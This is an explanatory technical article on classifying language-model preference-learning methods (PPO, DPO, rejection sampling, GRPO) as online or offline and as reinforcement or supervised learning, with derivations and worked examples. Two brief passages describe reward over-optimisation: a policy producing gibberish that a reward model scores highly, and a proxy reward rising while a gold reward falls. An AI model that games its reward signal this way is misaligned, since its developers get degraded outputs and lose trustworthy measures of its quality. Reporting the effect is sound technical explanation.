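# Online or offline, reinforcement or supervised learning: how to classify preference-learning algorithms for language models

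## Learning from preferences, and the two usual labels

Preference learning is a late stage of training large language models, in which developers adjust a model using judgements about which responses are better. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but the text contains little guidance on following instructions and a fair amount of toxic or false material. Developers then usually train the model on high-quality example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference learning follows, and it relies on the fact that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

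Researchers usually give each method two labels. The first is either reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces responses and learns from the reward they receive, or supervised learning, in which it learns from examples that include the right answer. The second is either online, for methods that obtain judgements during training, or offline, for methods that use judgements stored beforehand. Online methods tend to be labelled RL, and offline methods supervised. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard example of online RL, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is the standard example of an offline, supervised method.

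Suppose a team runs DPO without a stored dataset. At every training step the model writes two new responses to each prompt, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) picks the better one. The formula that turns the pair into a change in the model's weights is the same as with a stored dataset. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use nearly this example and classify DPO as online whenever it runs this way. They also reject both usual distinctions, online versus offline and reinforcement versus supervised learning, as ways of classifying algorithms. Whether they are right depends largely on what the algorithms do.

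### Preference pairs and the reward model

Each data point is a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y_w$ (preferred) and $y_l$ (rejected). In the procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as standard, the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. The responses can also come from other sources. The public dataset HH-RLHF holds about 170,000 chats in which an AI assistant gave two replies and a person marked the better one, while SHP, also public, holds 385,000 preferences over answers that humans wrote. Pairs are easy to collect, but *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that they omit how much better the winner was, and why.

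To get from comparisons to something a training algorithm can use, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on their two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

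Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

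Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate them. It is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs, which pushes the score of each preferred response above the score of its rejected partner. This is ordinary binary classification, so the classic RL pipeline already has a supervised stage in the middle of it. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no labeller has ever read.

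### The objective

What should the language model do with those scores? From here on the model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Simply maximizing the reward works badly, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training. A policy that drifts far enough may end up producing gibberish that happens to score well, as Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, warn. The usual objective therefore has a penalty for drifting:

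$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the initial policy, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. It also helps preserve variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

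PPO and DPO both start from this objective. They differ in how they pursue it.

### PPO

The first term of the objective is an average over responses that the policy generates. Generating a response means picking discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice, so the standard solution is RL. The reward model and this RL step together make up the classic pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

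One round of PPO begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy writes a response to each, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the drift penalty:

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Suppose a response has a score of 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy now assigns the response about 148 times the probability that the reference model does (a difference of 5 in log-probability). The penalty is then 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. Another network, called the value model or critic, estimates the expected reward. PPO raises the probability of choices that led to more reward than estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far these updates can move the policy from the version that generated the samples. The updated policy then generates new responses,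 and the process repeats.

This setup is complex because it needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and it generates text inside the training loop. Jiang and colleagues credit PPO with strong results but note that its sensitivity to hyperparameters (the settings developers choose by hand) makes training unstable, and that the value model takes up extra memory.

### DPO

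Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reach the same objective without that loop. Their derivation takes four steps.

The first is to solve the objective on paper. For any reward function $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

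This is because, for a single prompt, the objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r] + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi_r$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. However, $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response.

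The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The third step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The result expresses the probability of a human preference in terms of the best policy and the reference model, with no separate reward.

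The last step is to replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training and fit it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad u(y) = \beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $u(y)$ works as an implicit reward, which is high when the policy is more likely to write $y$ than the reference model is. The loss has the same form as the reward-model loss above. This is what Rafailov and colleagues mean when their subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

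The gradient of this loss raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit reward orders the pair. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If training brings the preferred response's implicit reward to 0.5 and the rejected one's to −0.5, the weight falls to about 0.27, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly contribute less to the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

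### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

A third method is simpler than either. The policy writes several responses, a judge picks out the good ones, and the policy trains on those as if they were human demonstrations, with the standard fine-tuning loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RS}} = -\sum_t \log\pi_\theta\big(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+\big)$$

where $y^+$ is a response that passed the selection and $t$ counts its tokens. The best-known version is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which uses a reward model as the judge. As Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, describe it, RAFT samples a large batch of instructions, has the current model answer them, ranks the results by reward, and keeps only the top fraction for fine-tuning. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. For mathematics a rule can take over the judging, by keeping the solutions that reach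 the correct answer. Meta's Llama-2-Chat went through a similar stage as a warm-up before PPO.

Rejection sampling wastes data. Gao and colleagues note that it discards low-reward responses and so learns nothing from them, whereas DPO lowers their probability. Rejection sampling is also the hardest of the three methods to label, because its loss is purely supervised, yet during RAFT training the policy generates the text it is trained on and a judge scores that text.

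### The traditional view, and the surveys behind it

Gao and colleagues report the traditional view in two slightly different forms. In their introduction, they write that RL methods such as RLHF need a reward model for online RL, while methods "based on supervised fine-tuning", among which they include DPO, optimize preferences directly in an offline setting. Later they write that RL methods can be online or offline, while supervised ones are typically offline. This looser form is easier to defend, because "RL" never strictly implied fresh judgements. For example, Shen and colleagues count as RL a method by Baheti and colleagues that applies RL to existing crowdsourced and internet data.

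Between these two passages, Gao and colleagues cite four earlier surveys, three of which classify methods in different ways. Shen and colleagues separate RL from supervised learning, then divide the supervised methods by whether the feedback is text or a ranking. Wang, Zhong and colleagues separate online from offline training. Jiang and colleagues sort methods by the objective that training maximizes, which gives four classes: RLHF, fine-tuning on preferred outputs, contrastive learning (raising the probability of preferred responses while lowering that of rejected ones), and training or generation conditioned on a description of the preference.

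| Survey | PPO | RAFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | RL | Supervised, text-based feedback | Supervised, ranking-based feedback |
| Wang and colleagues | Online | Online, "can also be used" offline | Offline |
| Jiang and colleagues | RLHF | Fine-tuning on preferred outputs | Contrastive learning |

The fourth citation is to Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Essence and Prospect*, a review of alignment approaches for big models.

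PPO and DPO get opposite classifications under both labels, which probably explains why the two labels came to look like one. RAFT is an exception, since Shen and colleagues classify it as supervised and Wang, Zhong and colleagues classify it as online. Both surveys date from 2023, a year before Gao and colleagues wrote. The pairing of RL with online and supervised with offline therefore comes largely from reading the surveys together, and none of the three uses it to classify algorithms. This makes the traditional view a weaker target for criticism, since a claim about what is "typically" true allows for exceptions like RAFT. It also means that people in the field were already treating the two labels as separable for at least one algorithm.

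Recent texts still describe DPO by contrast with RL. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says DPO aligns models in a "supervised learning-like fashion", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler and more stable because it needs no separate reward-modelling stage or RL optimization. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), researchers were still debating at the start of 2026 how supervised fine-tuning and RL differ in their effects on a model.

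### Why the view made sense

There are decent reasons to associate PPO with live feedback and DPO with stored feedback, but they are not all of the same kind.

PPO's reason lies in the procedure. Its objective averages over the policy's own responses, and the policy changes after every update, so the responses that need scoring did not exist when training began. A stored list of preferences between old responses cannot score them. Something has to be on hand to judge new text, and in RLHF that is the reward model. (Some researchers call RLHF offline anyway when the reward model stays fixed, because it then stands in for people whom nobody consults again, a dispute over the word "online" more than over the procedure.)

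DPO is associated with the offline label because of how it was first presented. "Direct Preference Optimization" describes sampling pairs from the reference model, having people label them to build an "offline dataset", and then minimizing the loss on that dataset. It lists the absence of sampling during fine-tuning as one of the method's main attractions. It also notes that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. If the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, the reference model is instead trained to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and whatever produced the data. The loss doesn't require any of this. Its derivation needs pairs with preferences attached, and the pairs enter only through the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

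Another reason to train offline is that it takes less work and computation. Gao and colleagues describe gathering data independently of the model's training as generally easier than collecting it from the current policy, largely because open preference datasets exist. Rafailov and colleagues say that RLHF requires significant computation, in part because it involves training several models and sampling inside the training loop. Wang, Zhong and colleagues give a similar reason for going offline, which is that the online procedure has several interacting models and many hyperparameters to tune. Shen and colleagues add that reward models can be flawed, although they also hold that supervised methods generalize less well to unfamiliar data and have a lower performance ceiling. They cite no experiment for the claim about the ceiling, and they group RAFT with DPO, so it is hard to know whether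 they attribute the ceiling to the supervised loss or to the data.

Cost is the least permanent of these reasons, because it depends on who judges the responses. Asking people to label fresh responses throughout a training run is slow and expensive, but Jiang and colleagues point out that stored datasets cannot keep up with what people would prefer among the model's current outputs. Language models can judge responses much more cheaply. Jiang and colleagues report that in summarization and dialogue, feedback from language models has matched or even surpassed the human level, though it is more prone to hallucination and to lapses in coherence and grammar. Using a language model as the judge makes it affordable to run DPO on fresh pairs.

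## What "online" and "offline" mean

In most reinforcement learning, the meaning of "online" is clear. A program playing a video game makes a move, the game returns a score, and the program learns from it. The game can give the true score for any move. In preference learning, people would have to judge the responses, but a reward model or another language model usually judges in their place. "Online" could then describe which model wrote the responses, when the judge compared them, or whether the judge itself learns from new preferences during training. Gao and colleagues admit in an appendix that the field has no unified definition.

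From here on, "online" and "offline" refer only to whether feedback is given during training or before it. A response is "on-policy" if the current policy generated it and "off-policy" if it came from anything else, including an older copy of the same model. Many authors use "online" to mean both that feedback arrives during training and that the responses are on-policy.

### One pair of answers, five training runs

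In this example, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is "Air scatters blue light more than red light", and answer B is "The sky reflects the sea". The policy is about to make its 500th update.

| Who wrote A and B | When the judge compares them | Does the judge learn from new preferences during training? | What happens at update 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model, or an older copy of the policy | Before training | No judge is running | The trainer loads A and B with a label that a person gave last month |
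| Another model, or an older copy of the policy | During training | No | The trainer loads A and B without a label, and a frozen reward model scores them |
| Another model, or an older copy of the policy | During training | Yes | The trainer loads A and B without a label, and a reward model that has just learned from new human choices scores them |
| The current policy | During training | No | The policy writes A and B, and a frozen reward model scores them |
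| The current policy | During training | Yes | The policy writes A and B, a person picks A, and the reward model learns from that choice before the policy does |

The table has no row for answers that the current policy writes but someone judged before training, because those answers did not exist yet. The first update is an exception, since the policy is still identical to the starting model. When a person judges every pair directly, there is no separate judge to update, because each judgement is already a new preference.

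Nearly everyone would call training offline if it uses old answers with old labels, and online if people compare fresh answers. People disagree about the cases in between, especially when a frozen reward model scores fresh answers, because PPO works this way in the classic pipeline.

### Is PPO online if the reward model never changes?

Gao and colleagues count training as online when a reward model scores each new response from the policy. They treat the score as a signal from the environment, so the policy is interacting with its environment in real time. Guo, Zhang and colleagues had taken the same view in February 2024, in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They define training as online when the current policy writes the responses and an "accessible preference function", such as a human labeller, a reward model or a language model, judges them. They conclude that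 the RL step of RLHF is "consistently online".

In the *Alignment Guidebook*, a tutorial from March 2024, Guo and Xiong classify the same run as on-policy but offline. Shangmin Guo is an author of both texts. The tutorial's test is whether training consults the preference oracle, the source of the true preferences, which in practice is people. A reward model contains only what it learned from stored comparisons, usually between responses from the starting model, so generating new text and scoring it with the reward model adds no information about what people want.

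The distinction between online and offline training can matter in practice. In one experiment, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled the training data for a proxy reward model. As the policy trained against the proxy, both models' scores rose at first, but later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. By then the policy had drifted out of the range where the proxy was reliable. Collecting new labels from the gold model during training could have revealed this.

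The dispute predates both texts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as an inherently online problem that developers turn into an offline one because they cannot afford to have people give feedback throughout training.

Both sides agree on the facts but disagree about which one the word "online" should describe. Guo and colleagues, who call the RL step online, also say that in the most common practice the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues mention the objection to fixed reward models and set it aside "for the sake of simplicity and clarity". People often don't state their definition, and then "online feedback helps" could mean that the policy should be trained on its own responses or that developers should keep collecting preferences, two recommendations with very different costs.

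Even on the stricter view, a frozen judge's feedback counts as online when the judge is the source of the preferences rather than an estimate fitted to earlier ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) simulate human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which converts two scores into a preference probability and draws a winner at random from it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also uses a large fixed reward model in place of human labellers. In these experiments the frozen model is the oracle, or source of preferences, so consulting it during training counts as collecting new preferences.

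### The Guidebook's seven cases

In the *Alignment Guidebook*, Guo and Xiong define online learning more broadly than in the test they apply to PPO. Learning is online if the algorithm can query the preference oracle "or its approximator" during training, and offline if it can query them only beforehand. Learning is on-policy if the responses come from the policy at that step. Guo and Xiong then classify seven kinds of run, but some of the labels do not follow from these definitions.

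| Training run | Their label | What their written definitions imply |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | On-policy, offline | On-policy, online |
| PPO with a new reward model for each version of the policy | On-policy, online | The same |
| DPO on a stored dataset | Off-policy, offline | The same |
| Repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning with a fixed reward model | On-policy, offline | Off-policy after the first update of each round, online |
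| Iterated online RLHF | On-policy, iterative online | The same |
| Iterative DPO | On-policy, iterative online | Mostly off-policy, iterative online |
| Online DPO | On-policy, fully online | The same |

The word "approximator" causes the trouble. A fixed reward model looks like a clear example of one. If it gives answer A a score of 1.4 and answer B a score of −0.3, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 1.7 into an estimated probability of about 85% that a person would prefer A. This estimate approximates what the oracle would return, and PPO queries the reward model at every batch, so PPO with a fixed reward model is online by the written definition.

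Later in the tutorial, Guo and Xiong drop the approximator and ask only whether anyone queries the oracle itself. This test correctly classifies PPO with a fixed reward model as offline, but it also classifies online DPO as offline whenever another language model does the labelling. The only reason they give for calling online DPO online is that it queries the approximator for every batch. If those queries count, PPO is online too, so neither test produces both of their labels.

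A third reading would justify all the online and offline labels: an approximator might count only when it adds something that the run's own stored preferences lack, as a large general-purpose language model plausibly does. This distinction is sensible, but the tutorial doesn't state it, and it is hard to reconcile with Xiong's next work. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) say that offline learning means having no further access to the oracle. Because human feedback was too expensive, they trained a preference model in advance on open-source datasets and used it to label new responses in rounds, which they call "online iterative RLHF". Apart from its loss function, this method is hard to distinguish from the repeated rejection sampling that the tutorial calls offline.

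The tutorial also uses "on-policy" loosely. In the version of iterative DPO it describes, each round starts again from the initial model and trains on every pair collected so far, which can include an old public dataset. At any given update, very few of those pairs come from the current policy. "On-policy" seems to mean here that a recent version of the policy generated the newest pairs.

The tutorial is still useful for classifying algorithms. It gives DPO three labels (offline, iterative online and fully online) and PPO two (offline and online). Guo and Xiong disagree with Gao and colleagues about the classic pipeline, but in both accounts the label depends on how developers run the algorithm.

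### Every batch, every few hundred batches, or a mixture

Developers can also collect feedback at different rates. Guo and Xiong call a run fully online if it queries the oracle or approximator for every batch, and iterative if it does so once every $T$ batches. (*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "sequential" more strictly, for an update after every pair.) In each iterative round, developers train the policy on all the preferences collected so far, use it to generate new response pairs, get labels for them, and add the labeled pairs to the dataset.

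Asghari and colleagues give a concrete picture of the range. Their experiments use 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, or 3,125 batches.

- In what they call offline RLHF, the starting model answers all the prompts, simulated people choose between the answers, and the reward model learns from those choices and then stays fixed.
- In periodic RLHF, one version of the policy answers 400 batches (25,600 comparisons). Developers then train a new reward model and a new policy from their initial weights on everything collected so far, and the new policy answers the next 400 batches. That makes about eight rounds.
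- In online RLHF, the reward model and the policy both change a little after every batch of 64.

Shorter periods keep the feedback closer to what the policy currently writes, but each round requires training two models from scratch. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* also cites cost as its reason for updating the policy only after large batches.

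In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead vary the freshness of the responses. They use one copy of the model to generate responses and another for training, and they copy the training weights across after every $s$ updates. The run is online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the starting model generates every response. They call $s=5$, 10 or 100 "semi-online". At $s=10$, responses come from a policy zero to nine updates behind the training copy. An off-the-shelf reward model, fixed at every setting, judges the responses to open-ended questions, so the stock of preferences does not grow.

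Hybrid runs start from stored preferences and add new ones. According to Guo and Xiong, Meta's Llama 2 project started with open-source preference datasets and kept them in the mixture as it collected new human comparisons. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) explains why this might be worthwhile. Offline methods are guaranteed to produce a near-optimal policy only if the stored data resembles what an optimally aligned model would write. Online exploration avoids that condition but requires many new labels, and starting from stored data could reduce that number. In a hybrid run, "online" and "offline" describe individual pairs better than the run as a whole.

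### Cases that test the definitions

Stored samples from the starting model are on-policy only for the first update. Suppose the starting model writes 50,000 pairs, people label them, and DPO then trains that same model on them. After the first update the policy has changed, so the data is off-policy. Gao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both state this rule explicitly. It is strict, since a policy one update old is nearly the same model, but it helps distinguish two gaps between the policy and the model that wrote the data. One exists at the start if a different model wrote the data, and the other grows as the policy trains. To check that the initial gap is real, Guo and colleagues measured how likely GPT-2 Large was to produce various summaries. It gave clearly lower probabilities to summaries from PaLM 2 than to its own.

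Some authors call data "on-policy" if it is close to what the policy would write, even if the policy didn't generate it. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) calls offline training on human-written code "effectively on-policy" because the model's pretraining data was also written by humans. By the definition above, this data is off-policy. How close it is to the policy's own output is an empirical question, and the paper presents its claim as an assumption that may hold for some samples and fail for others.

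**Old responses with live judgements.** A trainer could load unlabelled answers from an old dataset and have a judge compare them during the run. Gao and colleagues say that online and offline differ "merely" in whether the preference signal is generated in real time or stored, which would make this method online. But their pseudocode doesn't cover it, because one branch samples from the policy and gets live feedback, and the other loads responses and feedback together. Guo and colleagues' definition doesn't cover it either, because it requires fresh responses for training to count as online. Both groups say that online feedback on off-policy responses is possible but rare.

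If the judge is frozen, scoring old responses live makes no difference, because the same scores (apart from any randomness in the judge's output) could have been computed earlier and stored. Timing matters only if the responses are new or the judge has changed. This is a good reason to ask separately where the responses came from and whether the judge has changed, however one defines "online".

Large RL runs often generate text on one set of machines and train on another without making either wait, so responses can lag a few updates behind the policy being trained. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) calls the version of the policy that wrote a response its behaviour policy. Policy lag is the number of updates since then, and policy drift is how far the token probabilities have moved. A batch is fresh if no update has used it yet, but a fresh batch can still be stale if an older version of the policy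 wrote it.

A single response can even come from several versions of the model. In the system that *Li²SAO* (2026) studies, new weights can arrive while the model is partway through a response. Generation pauses, and the updated model continues from the existing text.

Developers deal with the lag in two main ways. They can cap it: *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a "Stale-$k$" rule, under which only responses at most $k$ updates old enter training. They can also reweight each token by the ratio

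$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability under the current policy}}{\text{probability under the policy that wrote it}}$$

If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and has 15% now, its weight is 1.5. *Motif 3* (2026) limits the age of responses to one step and restricts the weights to between 0.2 and 5, so that a few tokens with extreme weights can't dominate an update.

These runs combine live feedback with responses that are off-policy, though usually only slightly. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the phrase "Online Off-Policy RL" in its subtitle and describes responses from workers with slightly old weights as "approximately on-policy". Even without separate machines, PPO can make several updates on one batch, and every update after the first uses text from an outdated policy. So the claim that online feedback rarely goes with off-policy data is outdated, at least for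 RL on tasks such as mathematics, where much of this work is done. It was already doubtful in 2024 if one applies the strict definition to PPO. Gao and colleagues also describe off-policy data in their introduction as data collected in advance, which doesn't fit lagging responses, because these are off-policy but the model produces them during the run.

### How recent papers use the words

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on one meaning. Lanchantin and colleagues use "online" to describe how recently the generating model was updated. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also classifies learning by the source of the responses, calling it online if they are sampled from the current policy and offline if they are fixed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the terms this way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, where the online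 and offline runs share a loss function but get their responses from different sources. The judge in their online runs was trained on the same stored pairs that the offline runs use. On the stricter view, which counts training with a fixed reward model as offline, both kinds of run would be offline.

Papers about collecting preferences efficiently tend to use the stricter meaning. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), online RLHF means updating both the reward model and the policy as new preferences arrive. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) similarly describes offline RLHF as a setting where the fitted reward model doesn't influence which data gets collected. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses "offline RLHF" for learning from a fixed preference dataset, even though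 the method involves a reward model.

The two usages can give opposite labels to nearly the same run. When Lanchantin and colleagues train with $s=1$ on open-ended questions, the current policy generates every response and a frozen reward model scores it. They call this online. In the offline RLHF of Asghari and colleagues, the current policy also generates new responses at every update, and a frozen reward model also supplies the signal. The main difference is that the first reward model was off-the-shelf, while the second was trained on choices between the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues also switch between the two meanings. In their literature review, they say that online algorithms have an advantage because they sample on-policy, but their own offline baseline also does this during policy training.

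One alternative to relying on the word "online" is to classify methods by their data source. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) sorts them by whether they learn from on-policy or off-policy data, and it places online preference optimization between offline preference optimization and on-policy RL. This distinction shows whether the model being trained generated the responses, but not whether the judge ever receives new preferences.

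Researchers also tend to slip back into labeling the algorithm instead of the run. Lanchantin and colleagues introduce DPO as "an offline alignment algorithm" and then run it online. In their main text, Gao and colleagues count DPO as online when it runs on live feedback, but they end their appendix on terminology by calling RLHF methods online and DPO offline. The appendix may only be describing DPO as people usually run it. Taken literally, it contradicts the main text and restores the classification that Gao and colleagues set out to reject in their survey.

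## What "reinforcement learning" and "supervised learning" mean here

The other pair of labels, RL and supervised learning, concerns how a model learns. In current usage, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from experts, while RL updates the model from its own generations. They acknowledge that RL can also use stored data, but they reserve the term for online RL because online RL plays the larger role in current work.

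Gao and colleagues think the two kinds of method have much more in common than this contrast suggests. They rely mainly on a formula from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced the RL algorithm GRPO. The formula describes how different methods change the policy's weights.

### One formula for the update

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\delta(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

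The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that most increases the log-likelihood of one token. The number in front of it, $\delta$, is the gradient coefficient. A coefficient of 1 makes the token more likely, −1 gives an update of the same size in the opposite direction, and with 0 the token contributes nothing to the update. The formula averages over the $|y|$ tokens of the response and over the data source $\mathcal{D}$, which supplies prompts and responses.

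*DeepSeekMath* separates three components: the data source, the reward function that supplies the feedback, and the algorithm that turns the feedback into coefficients. Supervised fine-tuning gives every demonstration token a coefficient of 1. Rejection sampling fine-tuning gives a coefficient of 1 to responses that pass the selection and 0 to those that fail.

Policy gradient, the basic RL method behind PPO, takes a little more work. It maximizes the average reward of the policy's own responses. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that average is

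$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

so the coefficient is the reward. Probabilities always sum to 1, which means that $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. One can therefore subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward without changing the average update, and a good baseline makes the update less noisy. The coefficient becomes $r-b$. PPO gets its baseline from the value model and computes a separate coefficient, called the advantage, for each token. *DeepSeekMath* reduces PPO's coefficient to the advantage by assuming a single update per batch, so that PPO's limit on large changes never applies.

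For DPO, let $m = \big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big)/\beta$ be the log-ratio margin, where $u$ is the implicit reward. The margin measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and differentiating it gives a coefficient of $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the preferred response and $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ for the rejected one. Each coefficient depends on both responses, so the data source has to supply pairs.

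### How GRPO works

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a version of PPO without the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and expensive to train. It gets its baseline from other responses to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt.
2. A reward model or a rule scores each of them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage.
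4. The policy makes one or more updates, with PPO's limit on large changes and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty goes directly into the loss, whereas the classic pipeline subtracts it from the reward.

Suppose the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. A correct solution's advantage is larger when correct solutions are rarer. The full coefficient also has a drift term, $\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$, which is zero at the start. If the policy has doubled a token's probability and $\beta$ is 0.04, the value DeepSeek used, the drift term is −0.02. DeepSeek used a set of about 144,000 questions, sampled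 64 solutions per question, and made one update per batch.

### The length factor

The $1/|y|$ in the formula is correct for GRPO as DeepSeek defined it, but it doesn't match the original losses of the other methods.

| Method | Coefficient | Does the original loss divide by response length? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $1$ | No |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | $1$ for a pass, $0$ for a fail | No |
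| Policy gradient | $r-b$ | No |
| DPO | $\pm\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | No |
| GRPO | Advantage plus drift term | Yes |

The length factor changes what the policy learns. If one correct solution has 100 tokens and another has 400, a plain sum gives every token the same weight, while the length factor gives each token in the longer solution a quarter of the weight of a token in the shorter one. *Agent Q* (2024), which uses rejection sampling as a baseline for training web agents, writes the loss as a plain sum. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does the same for policy gradient.

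DPO fits the formula in *DeepSeekMath* only because the paper changes the DPO loss to average the log-ratios over each response's length. The paper's coefficient for DPO also omits the leading $\beta$ and refers to the probabilities of single tokens, although the derivative depends on both whole responses. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), common training packages no longer follow the formula for GRPO. They now divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

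The unified formula can still represent all the original losses, because multiplying a coefficient by $|y|$ cancels the length factor. But the published coefficients are not directly comparable across methods. From here on, they appear without the length factor.

### One pair, several algorithms

The policy has written two solutions to a problem. The correct one has a reward of 1, and the incorrect one has a reward of 0.

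| Algorithm | Coefficient of the correct solution | Coefficient of the incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, baseline 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO, with these two as the group | +1 | −1 |
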